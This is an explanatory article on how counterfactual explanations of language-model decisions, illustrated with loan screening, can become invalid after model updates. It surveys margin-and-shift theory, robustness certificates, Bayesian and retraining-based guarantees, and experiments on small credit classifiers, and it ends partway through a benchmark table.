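# Why counterfactual explanations of language models can fail after a model update

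## What a counterfactual says about a language model, and what an update changes

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a model would have made a different decision if its input had differed in a specified way. Researchers developed the idea in work on automated decisions about people, such as credit scoring, and have since applied it to language models, which produce text by predicting one piece at a time. Developers often replace these models, so a counterfactual that someone tested on one version may be false for the next, and the person relying on it may have no way of knowing.

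Suppose a lender uses a language model to screen loan applications. The model receives an application as text, including an income of 42,000, and rejects it. The lender changes only the income, to 48,000, and the model approves the application. The lender then tells the applicant that an income of 48,000 would have been enough. The original application is the factual input, x, and the edited version is the counterfactual, x'.

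Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave counterfactual explanations their usual form, with a loan example much like this one. The model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed constant. Such a statement describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model. It doesn't describe the model's internal workings, and this is much of its appeal when the model is too large for anyone to explain them.

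A counterfactual is valid if x' produces the stated decision. To test this on a language model, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, submit x' in a new context window without the original decision, because the first answer could bias the second.

A valid counterfactual is easy to find if the edit can be any size (an income of ten million would presumably also do), so most definitions add minimality: x' should change x no more than it must. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, write this as an optimisation problem, which is to find the input x' with the lowest cost(x, x') among all those for which M(x') differs from M(x), where M is the model. Mayne and colleagues measure how far a counterfactual is from minimal by its excess distance, which is the distance from x to the proposed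 counterfactual minus the distance from x to the nearest valid one. If an income of 46,000 would already have satisfied the lender's model, then 48,000 is valid but overshoots by 2,000. They could find the exact nearest valid input because they used very small inputs. In one task the model had to guess from a person's age and education whether she earned over $50,000, and they ran all 1,920 combinations. Nobody can do that for free text, where "minimal" means minimal among the edits someone tried. Wachter and colleagues also point out that the smallest edit is not always the most useful, since it may alter something the applicant cannot change.

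A complete table of that kind is a small decision surface, which is the function that maps every input to the model's probability for each possible decision. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the preferred decision changes. A valid counterfactual lies across the boundary from x, and a minimal one lies just across it.

### Reading a decision off a model that writes text

A credit-scoring model returns a score, but a language model returns text, so someone has to decide what counts as its decision. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine picks one of them. The simplest method is to use the probabilities themselves, before a token is picked. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) does this with yes-or-no questions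 about loans, visas, job offers and similar decisions, put to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. It takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, computes p = p(yes)/(p(yes) + p(no)), and converts the result to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The decision boundary is where the log-odds are zero, which means "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises p from 0.5 to 0.73.

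*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) applies the same idea to mortgages. It blocks every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny, then subtracts the logit of B from the logit of A. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before the scores are converted to probabilities. Because only two answers are allowed, the difference equals the log-odds of approval. It is positive when the model favors approval and negative when it favors denial, and its size measures how far the model is from a tie.

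The other method is to sample the model's answer many times and count the results. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) describes both methods and, for this one, estimates the probability of an answer as n/N, where n is the number of the N sampled texts that give it. Counting requires many runs and is noisy. For example, 55 approvals in 100 runs is within one standard error of an even split. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that reading the distribution gives the probability in a single trial. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites evidence that token probabilities approximate the frequencies from many identical queries, but this holds only when the first token is the answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, for models trained to follow instructions, first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the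 answer the model then wrote out, and it raised particular doubts about questions that a model is likely to refuse to answer.

Tamkin and colleagues guarded against this by checking that "yes" and "no" together took more than 99% of the probability on average. The mortgage study blocked all other tokens, which gives no such protection because it turns a would-be refusal into an approval or a denial. A counterfactual's validity therefore depends on how the decision is read, and one that is valid by token probabilities can fail in a live service that acts on the written answer, even without a model update.

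### Runs, wordings and versions

Suppose the applicant comes back with an income of 48,000 and the model rejects her. The lender may be using a new model, but even if the model is the same, two other kinds of variation could explain the rejection.

Repeated runs of the same model version can give different answers. If the service samples its answers, this is by design, and an application with an approval probability of 0.6 is rejected four times in ten. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, removes most of this variation but not all. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), following work at Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the rest to batching and rounding. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds its results, a different order gives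 slightly different logits.

These differences are small, and they matter only near a tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, over 32,640 next-token choices, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%, and in none when they repeated the run alone. In all 62, the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of 4.3% of the choices overall. The 0.05 figure depends on the number format, since the disturbances were eight times as large in a coarser one. If the top two tokens are "approve" and "deny", the gap between their logits is the distance from the decision boundary, so the finding implies that batching can overturn only decisions that were very nearly tied.

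A model that is steady from run to run may still treat two descriptions of the same facts differently. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) includes examples of loan applications with the same financial details, in which the version with frequent grammatical errors is rejected and the version in flawless English is approved. These are single examples and don't show how common the effect is. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) allows a rough comparison with run-to-run variation. At temperature zero, exact repeats of a prompt gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, and small changes to the prompt raised these figures to 57% and 27%. However, the figures count distinct texts, which may still contain the same decision.

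The better evidence on decisions comes from Mayne and colleagues, who put their income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings. The predictions were stable except in a narrow region around the decision boundary. Of the counterfactuals that had failed under the original wording, 91.4% failed under all 50. They sampled at temperature 1, so the results also include some run-to-run variation. The stability is reassuring for most inputs, but less so for minimal counterfactuals, which lie in that narrow region.

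A change of wording moves the input to another point on the decision surface without changing the surface itself. The lender's instructions to the model are also part of the input, so rewriting them moves every application to a new point, and applicants may well suspect that the lender has changed models even though the model is the same.

An update changes the surface by changing the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is one fixed set of weights, and a version is a checkpoint that a developer releases or serves under a name. When a new checkpoint replaces the old one, the probability of approval at x' will change even if the prompt is identical, because a different function now computes it. Here, non-stationarity refers only to this kind of change, which can be hard to detect from outside. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which treats batching effects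 separately, warns that cloud providers may put a new checkpoint behind an unchanged model name without announcing it. The customer then sees a different answer to the same question, which a near-tie can also produce without an update.

The applicant's circumstances can also change while she works towards 48,000. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, where "recourse" means advice that would reverse a decision. They held the classifier fixed and found that trends in the data alone can make such advice fail. These trends change the model's input, and they would need a separate remedy.

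### What stays true after an update

The lender's full claim is that a particular version of the model, under a particular prompt, settings and method of reading the answer, approves this application when 48,000 replaces 42,000. Later changes to the weights cannot make that claim false. This fits the semantics that Beckers (2025) offers in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, which describes a language model as a family of probability distributions over outputs given a prompt. To learn how the model would have answered another prompt, one runs it on that prompt, repeatedly if it samples. Beckers adds that different settings, such as temperature, in effect make different models, which is a good reason to record them. On this account, checking an old counterfactual requires only access to the old model. If the provider has withdrawn the old checkpoint, nobody can check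 the claim, though its truth has not changed.

How much an update matters depends on what the explanation was for. Wachter and colleagues name three purposes: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a better one. An update matters little for the first two, because they concern a decision already made. An applicant who disputes last year's rejection because the lender had her income wrong needs to know how last year's model used income. The third purpose concerns a future decision, and Wachter and colleagues tied it to the current model. They expected it to work where models vary little over time, or where the lender keeps a model "artificially frozen" for the individual. They also suggested that a lender could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual that the applicant meets within a set period. A lender that rents its language model from a provider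 may be unable to freeze it, but could still make that promise and overrule the model.

Without such a promise, the applicant bears the risk for a long time. De Toni and colleagues observe that improving one's debt-to-income ratio can take months and earning a degree takes years. *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation* (2023) describes someone who raises her salary by 5,000 as advised and finds that the updated model no longer gives the promised result. Such cases are called "unfortunate counterfactual events", a term that *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) credits to Ferrario and Loi.

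Audits have the same weakness, though people notice it less often. Tamkin and colleagues made many counterfactual comparisons by varying age, race and gender in otherwise identical cases. They found that Claude 2.0 gave favourable answers with higher probability for women and for non-white people, and with lower probability for older people. These findings are about Claude 2.0, so a regulator who wants to know about its successors has to run the cases again. A developer who uses counterfactuals to forecast how a model will treat next year's inputs has the same problem, unless there is some reason to think that updates won't change the model's behaviour on those inputs.

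### Four ways an update can spoil a counterfactual

Before the update, the model rejects x and approves x'. After the update, it may approve or reject each input, which gives four combinations. The old advice can fail in any of them.

The obvious failure is that the new version rejects both the original input and the old counterfactual, x'. The boundary has moved past 48,000, so the applicant who reached that income has wasted the effort. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues, 2022) measures this with "recourse outcome instability", the absolute difference between the old and new models' predictions at x'. For a yes-or-no decision, it is 1 if the outcome has flipped and 0 otherwise.

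The new version may instead approve both. The applicant would then get the loan on her present income of 42,000, making the advice pointless. She may not find out, because she was told to earn more before reapplying and so has good reason to wait.

The update may also reverse both decisions, so that the new version approves x and rejects x', and following the advice does harm. This cannot happen if only income changes and the model never penalises a higher income. A language model has no such guarantee, and most edits to a text, such as rephrasing the explanation for a missed payment, have no natural "more" or "less".

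Finally, the new version may still reject x and approve x', but with the boundary between them closer to x. An income of 43,000 would now be enough, while the applicant is still aiming for 48,000. The old advice still works, but following it takes a much larger raise than necessary. Pawelczyk and colleagues' measure of recourse action instability also captures this change. It is the distance between the old counterfactual and the one the same method would produce for the new model.

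Most studies of updates report a narrower measure, the share of counterfactuals valid on the old version that still produce the stated decision on the new one. This is the survival rate, which papers often call robustness. Jiang and colleagues define robustness to model changes this way, as agreement between the old and new models at x', and note that some work also requires the decision on x to stay the same. A survival rate computed at x' alone detects an update that rejects both inputs and one that reverses both decisions. However, a counterfactual still counts as a success if the applicant no longer needs the advice or if a sixth of the effort would have been enough.

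## Theory: when a moving boundary invalidates a counterfactual

An update invalidates a counterfactual when it lowers the model's log-odds at x' by more than the counterfactual had to spare. What it had to spare is its margin, which is the old version's log-odds for the stated decision at x'. The shift is the new version's log-odds at the same input minus the old version's. Adding the two gives the new log-odds:

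new log-odds at x' = margin + shift

The boundary is at zero, so x' survives exactly when margin + shift > 0. This is arithmetic and assumes nothing about the model or the update, so it holds even if the developer has replaced the whole model, as long as the lender reads the decision in the same way both times. But the lender knows only the margin when it gives the advice, and can't learn the shift until the new version exists.

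### The loan case in numbers

Suppose the rest of the application is fixed and the old version's log-odds of approval are 0.25 × (income − 47), where income is in thousands. The boundary is at 47,000, and each further thousand adds 0.25 to the log-odds. The applicant's income of 42,000 gives log-odds of −1.25, or an approval probability of 0.22. The counterfactual income of 48,000 gives log-odds of 0.25, or a probability of 0.56.

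After the update, the log-odds are 0.25 × (income − 49.5). The boundary has moved up by 2,500, which lowers the log-odds by 0.625 at every income. At 48,000, they fall from 0.25 to −0.375, the probability drops to 0.41, and the model rejects the application. If the lender had told the applicant to reach 52,000, the margin before the update would have been 1.25 in log-odds. The same shift would have left log-odds of 0.625 and a probability of 0.65, so the model would still have approved the application.

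The shift is the same everywhere in this example because the slope did not change. In a language model it can differ greatly between inputs, so a large margin at one input may offer less protection than a small margin elsewhere. Suppose a counterfactual adds a paragraph explaining a missed payment, and the old version approves it with a margin of 2. If the developer has since trained the model to discount undocumented explanations, the shift on that text might be −3, enough to reverse the approval, while an application that changes only the income figure is hardly affected. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues cite a similar result for complex non-linear classifiers, where a high score at x' may not be enough to keep a counterfactual valid. The cited work addresses this by looking for counterfactuals in regions where the model's output changes slowly between inputs.

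### Treating the shift as random

Before the update, the lender can at best describe the shifts it thinks likely. The simplest description is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The counterfactual fails if the shift is below −margin, which has probability Φ(−margin/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is the counterfactual's fragility for that kind of update. With s = 0.5, the fragility is 31% at a margin of 0.25 and 0.6% at a margin of 1.25.

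If the shift has a nonzero mean μ, the formula becomes Φ(−(margin + μ)/s). A negative mean leaves less margin to absorb random variation. The table below gives the fragility of four versions of the advice, all with s = 0.5. The last column uses the worked example's shift, −0.625, as the mean.

| Income advised | Raise needed from 42,000 | Margin | Fragility, mean shift 0 | Fragility, mean shift −0.625 |
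|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 6,000 | 0.25 | 31% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 8,000 | 0.75 | 7% | 40% |
| 52,000 | 10,000 | 1.25 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 54,000 | 12,000 | 1.75 | 0.02% | 1.2% |

A mean of +0.625 would reduce the fragility of the 48,000 advice to 4%, but it would also bring more applicants over the boundary without a raise.

These small failure probabilities depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. If the lender knows only that the mean is zero and the standard deviation s is 0.5, Cantelli's inequality (a one-sided form of Chebyshev's) implies that the failure probability is at most s²/(s² + margin²), which is 14% at a margin of 1.25. If most changes are small but a few are very large, the probability could be much closer to 14% than to 0.6%. Language model updates may well follow this pattern, since a developer can release several minor revisions and then a new generation.

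All applicants face the same new version of the model. If it lowers the log-odds by about the same amount for everyone, as in the worked example, the counterfactuals for applicants with a margin of 0.25 either all fail or all hold. So a fragility of 31% doesn't mean that 31 of every 100 will fail, and a lender that advises thousands of people can't rely on the failures averaging out.

### Why minimal counterfactuals are the most exposed

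A perfectly minimal counterfactual has almost no margin. If the shift is as likely to be negative as positive, such a counterfactual fails half the time, however small the update is, because Φ(0) is one half for any value of s. If a small update also has a slight bias against approval, the failure rate can approach 100%.

Standard search methods can lead to these inputs. In the formulation that *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) builds on, the search moves the score at x' towards a target, and a target score of zero lies on the boundary. The paper adds a penalty to keep the search away from fragile points, but it covers only cases where the applicant slightly misses the prescribed values and the model stays fixed.

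*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) states the conflict as a proposition that the expected probability of invalidation falls as the counterfactual gets farther from the original input. For a single number such as income, this follows directly from the table. For text, a larger edit doesn't always have a larger margin. Adding the words "with a guarantor" might raise the log-odds more than rewriting a whole page. But if a lender requires a larger margin, the smallest edit that meets the requirement will always be the same size or larger, because every edit with a margin of at least 1 also has a margin of at least 0.5. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) plots this trade-off between validity and distance for several search algorithms.

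The calculation can also use a fixed shift and a population of counterfactuals. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) does this for a linear model and normally distributed counterfactuals, and derives a lower bound on the probability that a counterfactual fails under the new model. The bound shrinks exponentially with the square of the ratio between the average margin and the standard deviation of the margins. If a search method produces counterfactuals close to the boundary, many of them can therefore be expected to fail. However, the bound stays above zero even if the shift is zero, because a normal distribution puts some counterfactuals on the wrong side of the old boundary. The bound therefore combines failures of survival with failures of base validity, in which the counterfactual never worked on the old model.

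### Certificates for bounded changes to the weights

No counterfactual stays valid under every possible update, because the new model could reject every input. A guarantee of validity must therefore specify which updates it covers. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) defines robustness relative to a stated set or distribution of future classifiers. Existing guarantees differ mainly in how that set is chosen.

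The set of possible updated models can be taken to include every model with the same architecture whose parameters all lie within some distance δ of the old ones. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, certify a counterfactual if all of these infinitely many models give the stated decision. Their smallest example has log-odds of −x₁ + x₂ and a δ of 0.1. The factual input is (0.7, 0.5), and the first counterfactual is (0.7, 0.7), which lies exactly on the boundary and by their convention counts as approved. It fails because the worst weights within the bound, −1.1 and 0.9, lower its log-odds to −0.14. A second counterfactual, at (0.7, 0.86), has log-odds of 0.16. In this linear model, changing the weights can lower that by at most δ times the sum of the inputs, or 0.1 × 1.56 = 0.156, so the log-odds stay positive and the counterfactual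 passes. The certificate is thus the margin-and-shift condition applied to the worst possible shift, and here the certified counterfactual changes x₂ by 0.36 instead of 0.2.

For a neural network, the calculation has to go through every layer. Jiang and colleagues replace each weight with an interval and use a mixed-integer linear program to find the lowest log-odds the network can output within those intervals. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables indicate which of the network's units are switched on. If the lowest log-odds are zero or above, x' is certified. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) makes the same requirement a constraint on the search for counterfactuals.

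A strict form of the certificate also requires every model in the set to keep rejecting x, though Jiang and colleagues let users drop this requirement because many applications do not need it.

In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) proved that deciding whether models within the bound can disagree about x' is NP-complete, which practically rules out an exact method that scales to large networks. They instead sample weight changes within the bound to produce a certificate that holds with a chosen level of confidence.

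A harder problem is that distance between parameters is a poor measure of how much a model's decisions have changed. The loan model, 0.25 × income − 11.75, has two parameters, and the update changed only the second, by −0.625. A certificate that covers this update needs a δ of at least 0.625 for both parameters. It must then also cover a model in which the weight on income is −0.375, so a higher income counts against the applicant and no income can be certified. If the lender instead measures income in tens of thousands above 47,000, the old model becomes 2.5 × income and the update still subtracts 0.625. The old and updated models make the same decisions as before, but a δ of 0.625 now certifies every income from about 50,300 upwards.

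The old and new language models do not always share an architecture, as the theory assumes. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually keeps the architecture. But a new generation may have more layers or a different vocabulary, in which case the distance between the old and new weights is undefined and cannot be bounded.

Even when the architecture stays the same, a large enough δ will always cover the update, but the resulting certificate is probably useless. Take one unit with 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, and let every weight move by up to 0.001. In the worst case the unit's total moves by 4.1, while independent random changes of that size would typically move it by about 0.06. A certificate has to allow for 4.1, and a language model passes its results through many such layers. Its attention steps also multiply intermediate values by one another,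 which a linear program can only approximate. Finally, the method requires the weights, and a lender that rents its model doesn't have them. A developer with both checkpoints doesn't need the certificate, because it can run x' on the new one.

### Updates that leave behaviour alone on average

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) starts from the observation that a model's parameters can change a lot while its predictions hardly change. It drops the bound on the weights and defines a "naturally-occurring" model change by its effect on predictions. Marzari and colleagues describe the definition as three conditions: the new model's expected output at an input equals the old model's output, the variance of the new model's output is small for realistic inputs, and neither model's output changes too abruptly as the input varies. Under such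 a change, counterfactuals with a high enough stability score remain valid with high probability. Xu and Wu (2024), in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, widen the definition and prove a probabilistic guarantee for the wider class of changes.

The first condition restates the zero-mean shift in probabilities instead of log-odds. Small changes to the weights do not guarantee that it holds. Marzari and colleagues constructed a tiny network whose output at a counterfactual was 0.52, allowed each weight to move by up to 0.3 in either direction with equal chance, and showed that the average output was no longer 0.52. A change can also move the weights any distance and still satisfy the definition. A guarantee for one kind of change therefore does not carry over to the other.

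Retraining on the same data with a new random seed plausibly has no preferred direction, so the zero-mean assumption may be reasonable there. It is much less reasonable when a developer updates a language model on purpose. A developer who wants the model to be more cautious about lending, or to stop rewarding fluent prose, intends to change the scores of the affected applications, so their mean shift is not zero. The table shows that a mean of −0.625 raises fragility from 0.6% to 11%. The assumption could still hold for inputs unrelated to the developer's purpose, but someone outside the company can't easily tell which inputs those are.

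### A population of retrained models

*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) presents BetaRCE, a method that represents future models as a probability distribution over complete retrainings of the model. The user chooses what may vary between retrainings, for example the random seed, the sample of training data or the number of layers. BetaRCE then gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model drawn from this distribution will still give the stated decision at x'.

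To test a counterfactual x', the user trains k models from the population and runs x' on each. BetaRCE starts with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability, with both parameters set to 0.5. Each model that gives the stated decision adds 1 to the first parameter, and each model that doesn't adds 1 to the second. The method accepts x' if a low quantile of the resulting distribution is at least the survival probability the user asked for. If x' fails, the method searches outwards from it for the nearest input that is valid on the old model and passes the test. The user trains the k models only once and reuses them for all counterfactuals.

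The number of models limits what anyone can claim. In the table of settings that Stępka and colleagues provide, at 95% confidence, one model that agrees supports a survival probability of only 0.158. Twelve models that all agree support 0.753, and 36 support 0.905. (These entries are on the cautious side. They match a flat starting distribution and a 2.5% tail, whereas the rule as the paper writes it, with a 5% tail, gives about 0.23 for one model and 0.95 for 36.)

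BetaRCE suits language models because it needs only the models' answers and allows the architecture to change. However, it requires samples from the population that the next version will come from. A lender that fine-tunes its own small model every quarter could approximate that population fairly well by repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds and resampled records, although next quarter's records may reflect a different economy. A lender that rents a large model can't retrain it 36 times, and doesn't know what data or methods the provider will use next. It might substitute the provider's earlier versions, but four of them in full agreement would support a lower bound of only 0.478 by the published table. Even that bound assumes that the next version is a random draw from the same population, which a deliberately improved product is not. Stępka and colleagues note that the bounds do not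 hold for changes from outside the population.

In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (April 2026), Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski also use a group of retrained models, but their method does not provide the guarantee. They train 40 models on resampled data and record the models' average probability of approval, or consensus, for each training example. They then train a normalizing flow, a generative model that estimates how common different inputs are, to learn which inputs are typical at each level of consensus. The method searches for a nearby x' that is reasonably typical of inputs whose consensus is at least γ. The user can raise γ to move x' further from the boundary without retraining anything.

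Kostrzewa and colleagues say that validity depends on how well the flow has learned and "is not formally guaranteed". They also describe γ as the fraction of models that must agree, which is what matters to the applicant, but the method controls the models' average probability instead. If six models in ten give approval a probability of 0.9 and the other four give it 0.3, the average is 0.66, yet four models in ten reject the application. For a language model, the method would need a flow over whole documents rather than the short rows of numbers they used, and it would still need the retrained models.

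### Bayesian guarantees

A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, in place of a single set. Its prediction is the average over that distribution. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, use this to generate what they call probabilistically safe counterfactuals (PSCE). The search looks for an x' at which the average probability of the stated decision is high, at least 95% for example, and varies little across the posterior. New training data change the posterior, and the theorem limits how far the average can then fall:

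new average ≥ old average − 2√(KL/2)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new posterior from the old. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. The proof first bounds the difference between the averages by twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two posteriors give to the same set of weights. Pinsker's inequality then bounds this distance by √(KL/2). If the old average is 0.95, the new one stays above 0.5 as long as KL is below 0.10125. The theorem's factor of 2 is unnecessary for quantities between 0 and 1, and without it the limit on KL rises to 0.405.

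Duell and Fan also bound the variance after the update by its old limit plus 6√(KL/2). The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so this bound adds no information once KL passes about 0.0035. In their main demonstration, they kept KL under 0.0005 by adding 1% more data at a time and updating only the last layer at a very low learning rate. They acknowledge that the bound is meaningful only for updates about that small.

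A language model has so many weights that the condition is very hard to meet. Suppose a model has a billion weights, the posterior treats them as independent and normal, and an update moves their means without changing their spread. KL is then half the sum of the squared movements, measured in standard deviations. To keep KL below even the more generous limit of 0.405, the typical weight can move by only about one 35,000th of its standard deviation. If each weight moves by 1% of a standard deviation, KL is 50,000 and the bound is far below zero, so the theorem can no longer show that the model's decisions barely changed, even though they may have. If the new version has a different architecture, its posterior covers a different set of weights, and KL is undefined.

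The theorem also concerns an average over many possible models, while a language-model service normally runs one checkpoint, so the applicant's result depends on that one model. Even if the new average stays above one half, most models in the posterior may reject x'. For example, if 60% of them give approval a probability of 0.3 and the rest give it 0.9, the average is 0.54, but 60% of the models reject x'.

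## Retraining experiments on small classifiers

The theory doesn't determine how large a shift an ordinary update produces. Researchers can measure this by generating counterfactuals for one model, changing the model, and counting how many of the same counterfactuals still produce the stated decision. With small classifiers, they can repeat the test on hundreds of changed models, which would take too much compute with a large language model.

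### Models of similar accuracy

In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) observed that several different models often fit the same data about equally well. If a lender could just as easily have chosen another model, advice that works only on the chosen one looks almost arbitrary. They generated counterfactuals for one model and tested them on others whose error rates were within about five percentage points of the first model's. They used two sets of credit records, "Give Me Some Credit" and HELOC, which covers American homeowners who applied for a line of credit. Sometimes the type of model changed too, so a counterfactual made for a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) might have to work on a linear model.

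Two of the three search methods were "sparse", meaning they looked for the smallest edit that changed the decision. The third looked for inputs that resemble real applicants. It used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild them. The autoencoder's counterfactuals remained valid more often in almost every comparison, though they did slightly worse on HELOC when the model changed from a random forest to a linear one. They also required larger changes from the applicant.

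One of their examples suggests why the realistic counterfactuals stayed valid after retraining. An applicant had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. One sparse method's counterfactual reduced the 30-to-59-day delays to two and added two delays of 60 to 89 days, of which the applicant had none. The autoencoder's counterfactual had no late payments, which is typical of the people the model correctly approves. The training data contain many such people, so any accurate model must classify them similarly. Few real records resemble the sparse counterfactual, so accurate models can classify it differently.

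Pawelczyk and colleagues obtained their alternative models by varying the training settings. This is more like a lender choosing between candidate models than updating a model already in use.

### Changing only the seed or one training record

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, tested small changes to training. For each of six datasets, they trained a base neural network and 100 variants that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They trained another 100 variants from identical initial weights, but left one record out of the training data each time. They also made the hardware's calculations repeatable, so rounding differences between runs could not explain the results.

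The table shows how often counterfactuals failed on two of the datasets. Distance is the average size of the edit and is comparable only within a dataset.

| Search method | HELOC: distance | One record removed | New seed | Taiwanese credit: distance | One record removed | New seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest edit (straight-line distance) | 0.11 | 55% | 61% | 2.65 | 27% | 72% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.32 | 4% | 11% | 0.75 | 4% | 24% |
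| Van Looveren and Klaise | 0.45 | 25% | 34% | 2.82 | 29% | 53% |
| Autoencoder | 1.35 | 5% | 15% | 4.24 | 2% | 20% |
| Smallest edit + Stable Neighbor Search | 1.71 | 0% | 0% | 4.68 | 0% | 4% |

On HELOC, removing a single record from a dataset of several thousand invalidated more than half of the smallest edits. The worst result was on a dataset of seizure recordings, where 94% of the counterfactuals from projected gradient descent failed under either change. (This method takes steps towards the desired decision within a fixed distance of x, and extends the distance until it finds a counterfactual.)

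Counterfactuals with larger edits did not reliably survive retraining more often. On the Taiwanese data, the method that aimed for the smallest edit made edits more than three times as large as projected gradient descent did, and its counterfactuals failed three times as often after retraining with a different seed. When Black and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict each counterfactual's failure rate from the size of its edit, the line explained 17% of the variation on HELOC and 6% or less on the other datasets. This analysis pools counterfactuals from different search methods, so it doesn't rule out that making a particular counterfactual's edit larger would help.

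Earlier work had proved that, in linear models, moving a counterfactual further from the original input helps it survive retraining. The boundary in those models is a single flat surface, so an input that moves directly away from it always gains margin. A neural network's boundary can have several pieces. Black and colleagues proved that, even in a network with one hidden layer, a point can move further from one piece and end up exactly on another. Suppose a lender's model approves incomes between 47,000 and 60,000 but rejects higher ones as implausible for the applicant's job. For an applicant who earns 42,000, changing the income to 59,000 is a larger edit than changing it to 52,000, but 59,000 is only 1,000 from the nearest boundary, while 52,000 is 5,000 from it.

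One proposal is to look at how confident the model is at the counterfactual x' and how quickly its output changes nearby. The standard measure of the second property is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K such that, for any two inputs in a given region, the output changes by at most K times the distance between them. A small K means that the output changes slowly in that region.

In the loan example, two counterfactuals can have the same margin of 1 but respond differently to an update. Near the first, each extra thousand of income adds 0.1 to the log-odds, while near the second it adds 1. If an update moves the whole surface 2,000 towards higher incomes, the log-odds fall by 0.2 at the first and by 2 at the second, so only the first survives. Dividing the margin by the slope gives the approximate distance from x' to the boundary, which is 10,000 for the first and 1,000 for the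 second. This distance can be very different from the size of the edit, which is the distance from x' to x.

A theorem by Black and colleagues covers networks in which only the final layer changes. It bounds the change in the network's average gradient over a chosen set of inputs by an amount proportional to K. Since the gradient indicates the direction of a nearby boundary, a small K suggests that the boundary will stay roughly where it was. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not bound the failure rate.

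Stable Neighbor Search, which builds on this idea, starts from a valid counterfactual and looks nearby for an input x' with a higher average confidence. It averages the model's confidence at ten points on the straight line from an all-zeros input to x'. A high average suggests that confidence rises early and then levels off. This is only a rough measure of flatness around x', because most of the line may lie far from x'. The method also raises confidence at x' itself, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from flatness.

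When Stable Neighbor Search started from the smallest edits, failures after a change of seed fell from 61% to zero on HELOC and from 72% to 4% on the Taiwanese data. But the HELOC edits became about 15 times as large, and Black and colleagues accept that a stable counterfactual generally has to be larger than the minimum. The direction of the extra movement also matters. On the Taiwanese data, when Stable Neighbor Search started from the results of projected gradient descent, the average distance was 2.78 and 11% of the counterfactuals failed. Van Looveren and Klaise's method moved almost exactly as far, but 53% failed.

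### The same counterfactuals under eight kinds of change

Later methods were hard to compare because their developers tested them on different changed models, often just one per dataset. In September 2026, Kostrzewa and Zięba published a benchmark that tests every method on the same changed models. It uses four datasets of numeric records: Breast Cancer, Diabetes, Wine Quality and HELOC. For each dataset, they trained five base networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each, starting from different initial weights. They then made 25 changed versions of every base network for each of eight kinds of change, or 200 per base network and 4,000 in all.

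The table lists the changes by prediction disagreement, the share of test records on which the old and new networks gave different decisions. The figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Kind of change | What Kostrzewa and Zięba did | Prediction disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Redrew the training records at random, allowing repeats | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Changed the number or width of the layers | 4.69% |
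| New initialization | Changed the random seed | 4.57% |
| Label update | Flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Changed the optimizer, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% |
| Data addition | Added some or all of a reserved set of records | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | Removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records | 1.87% |
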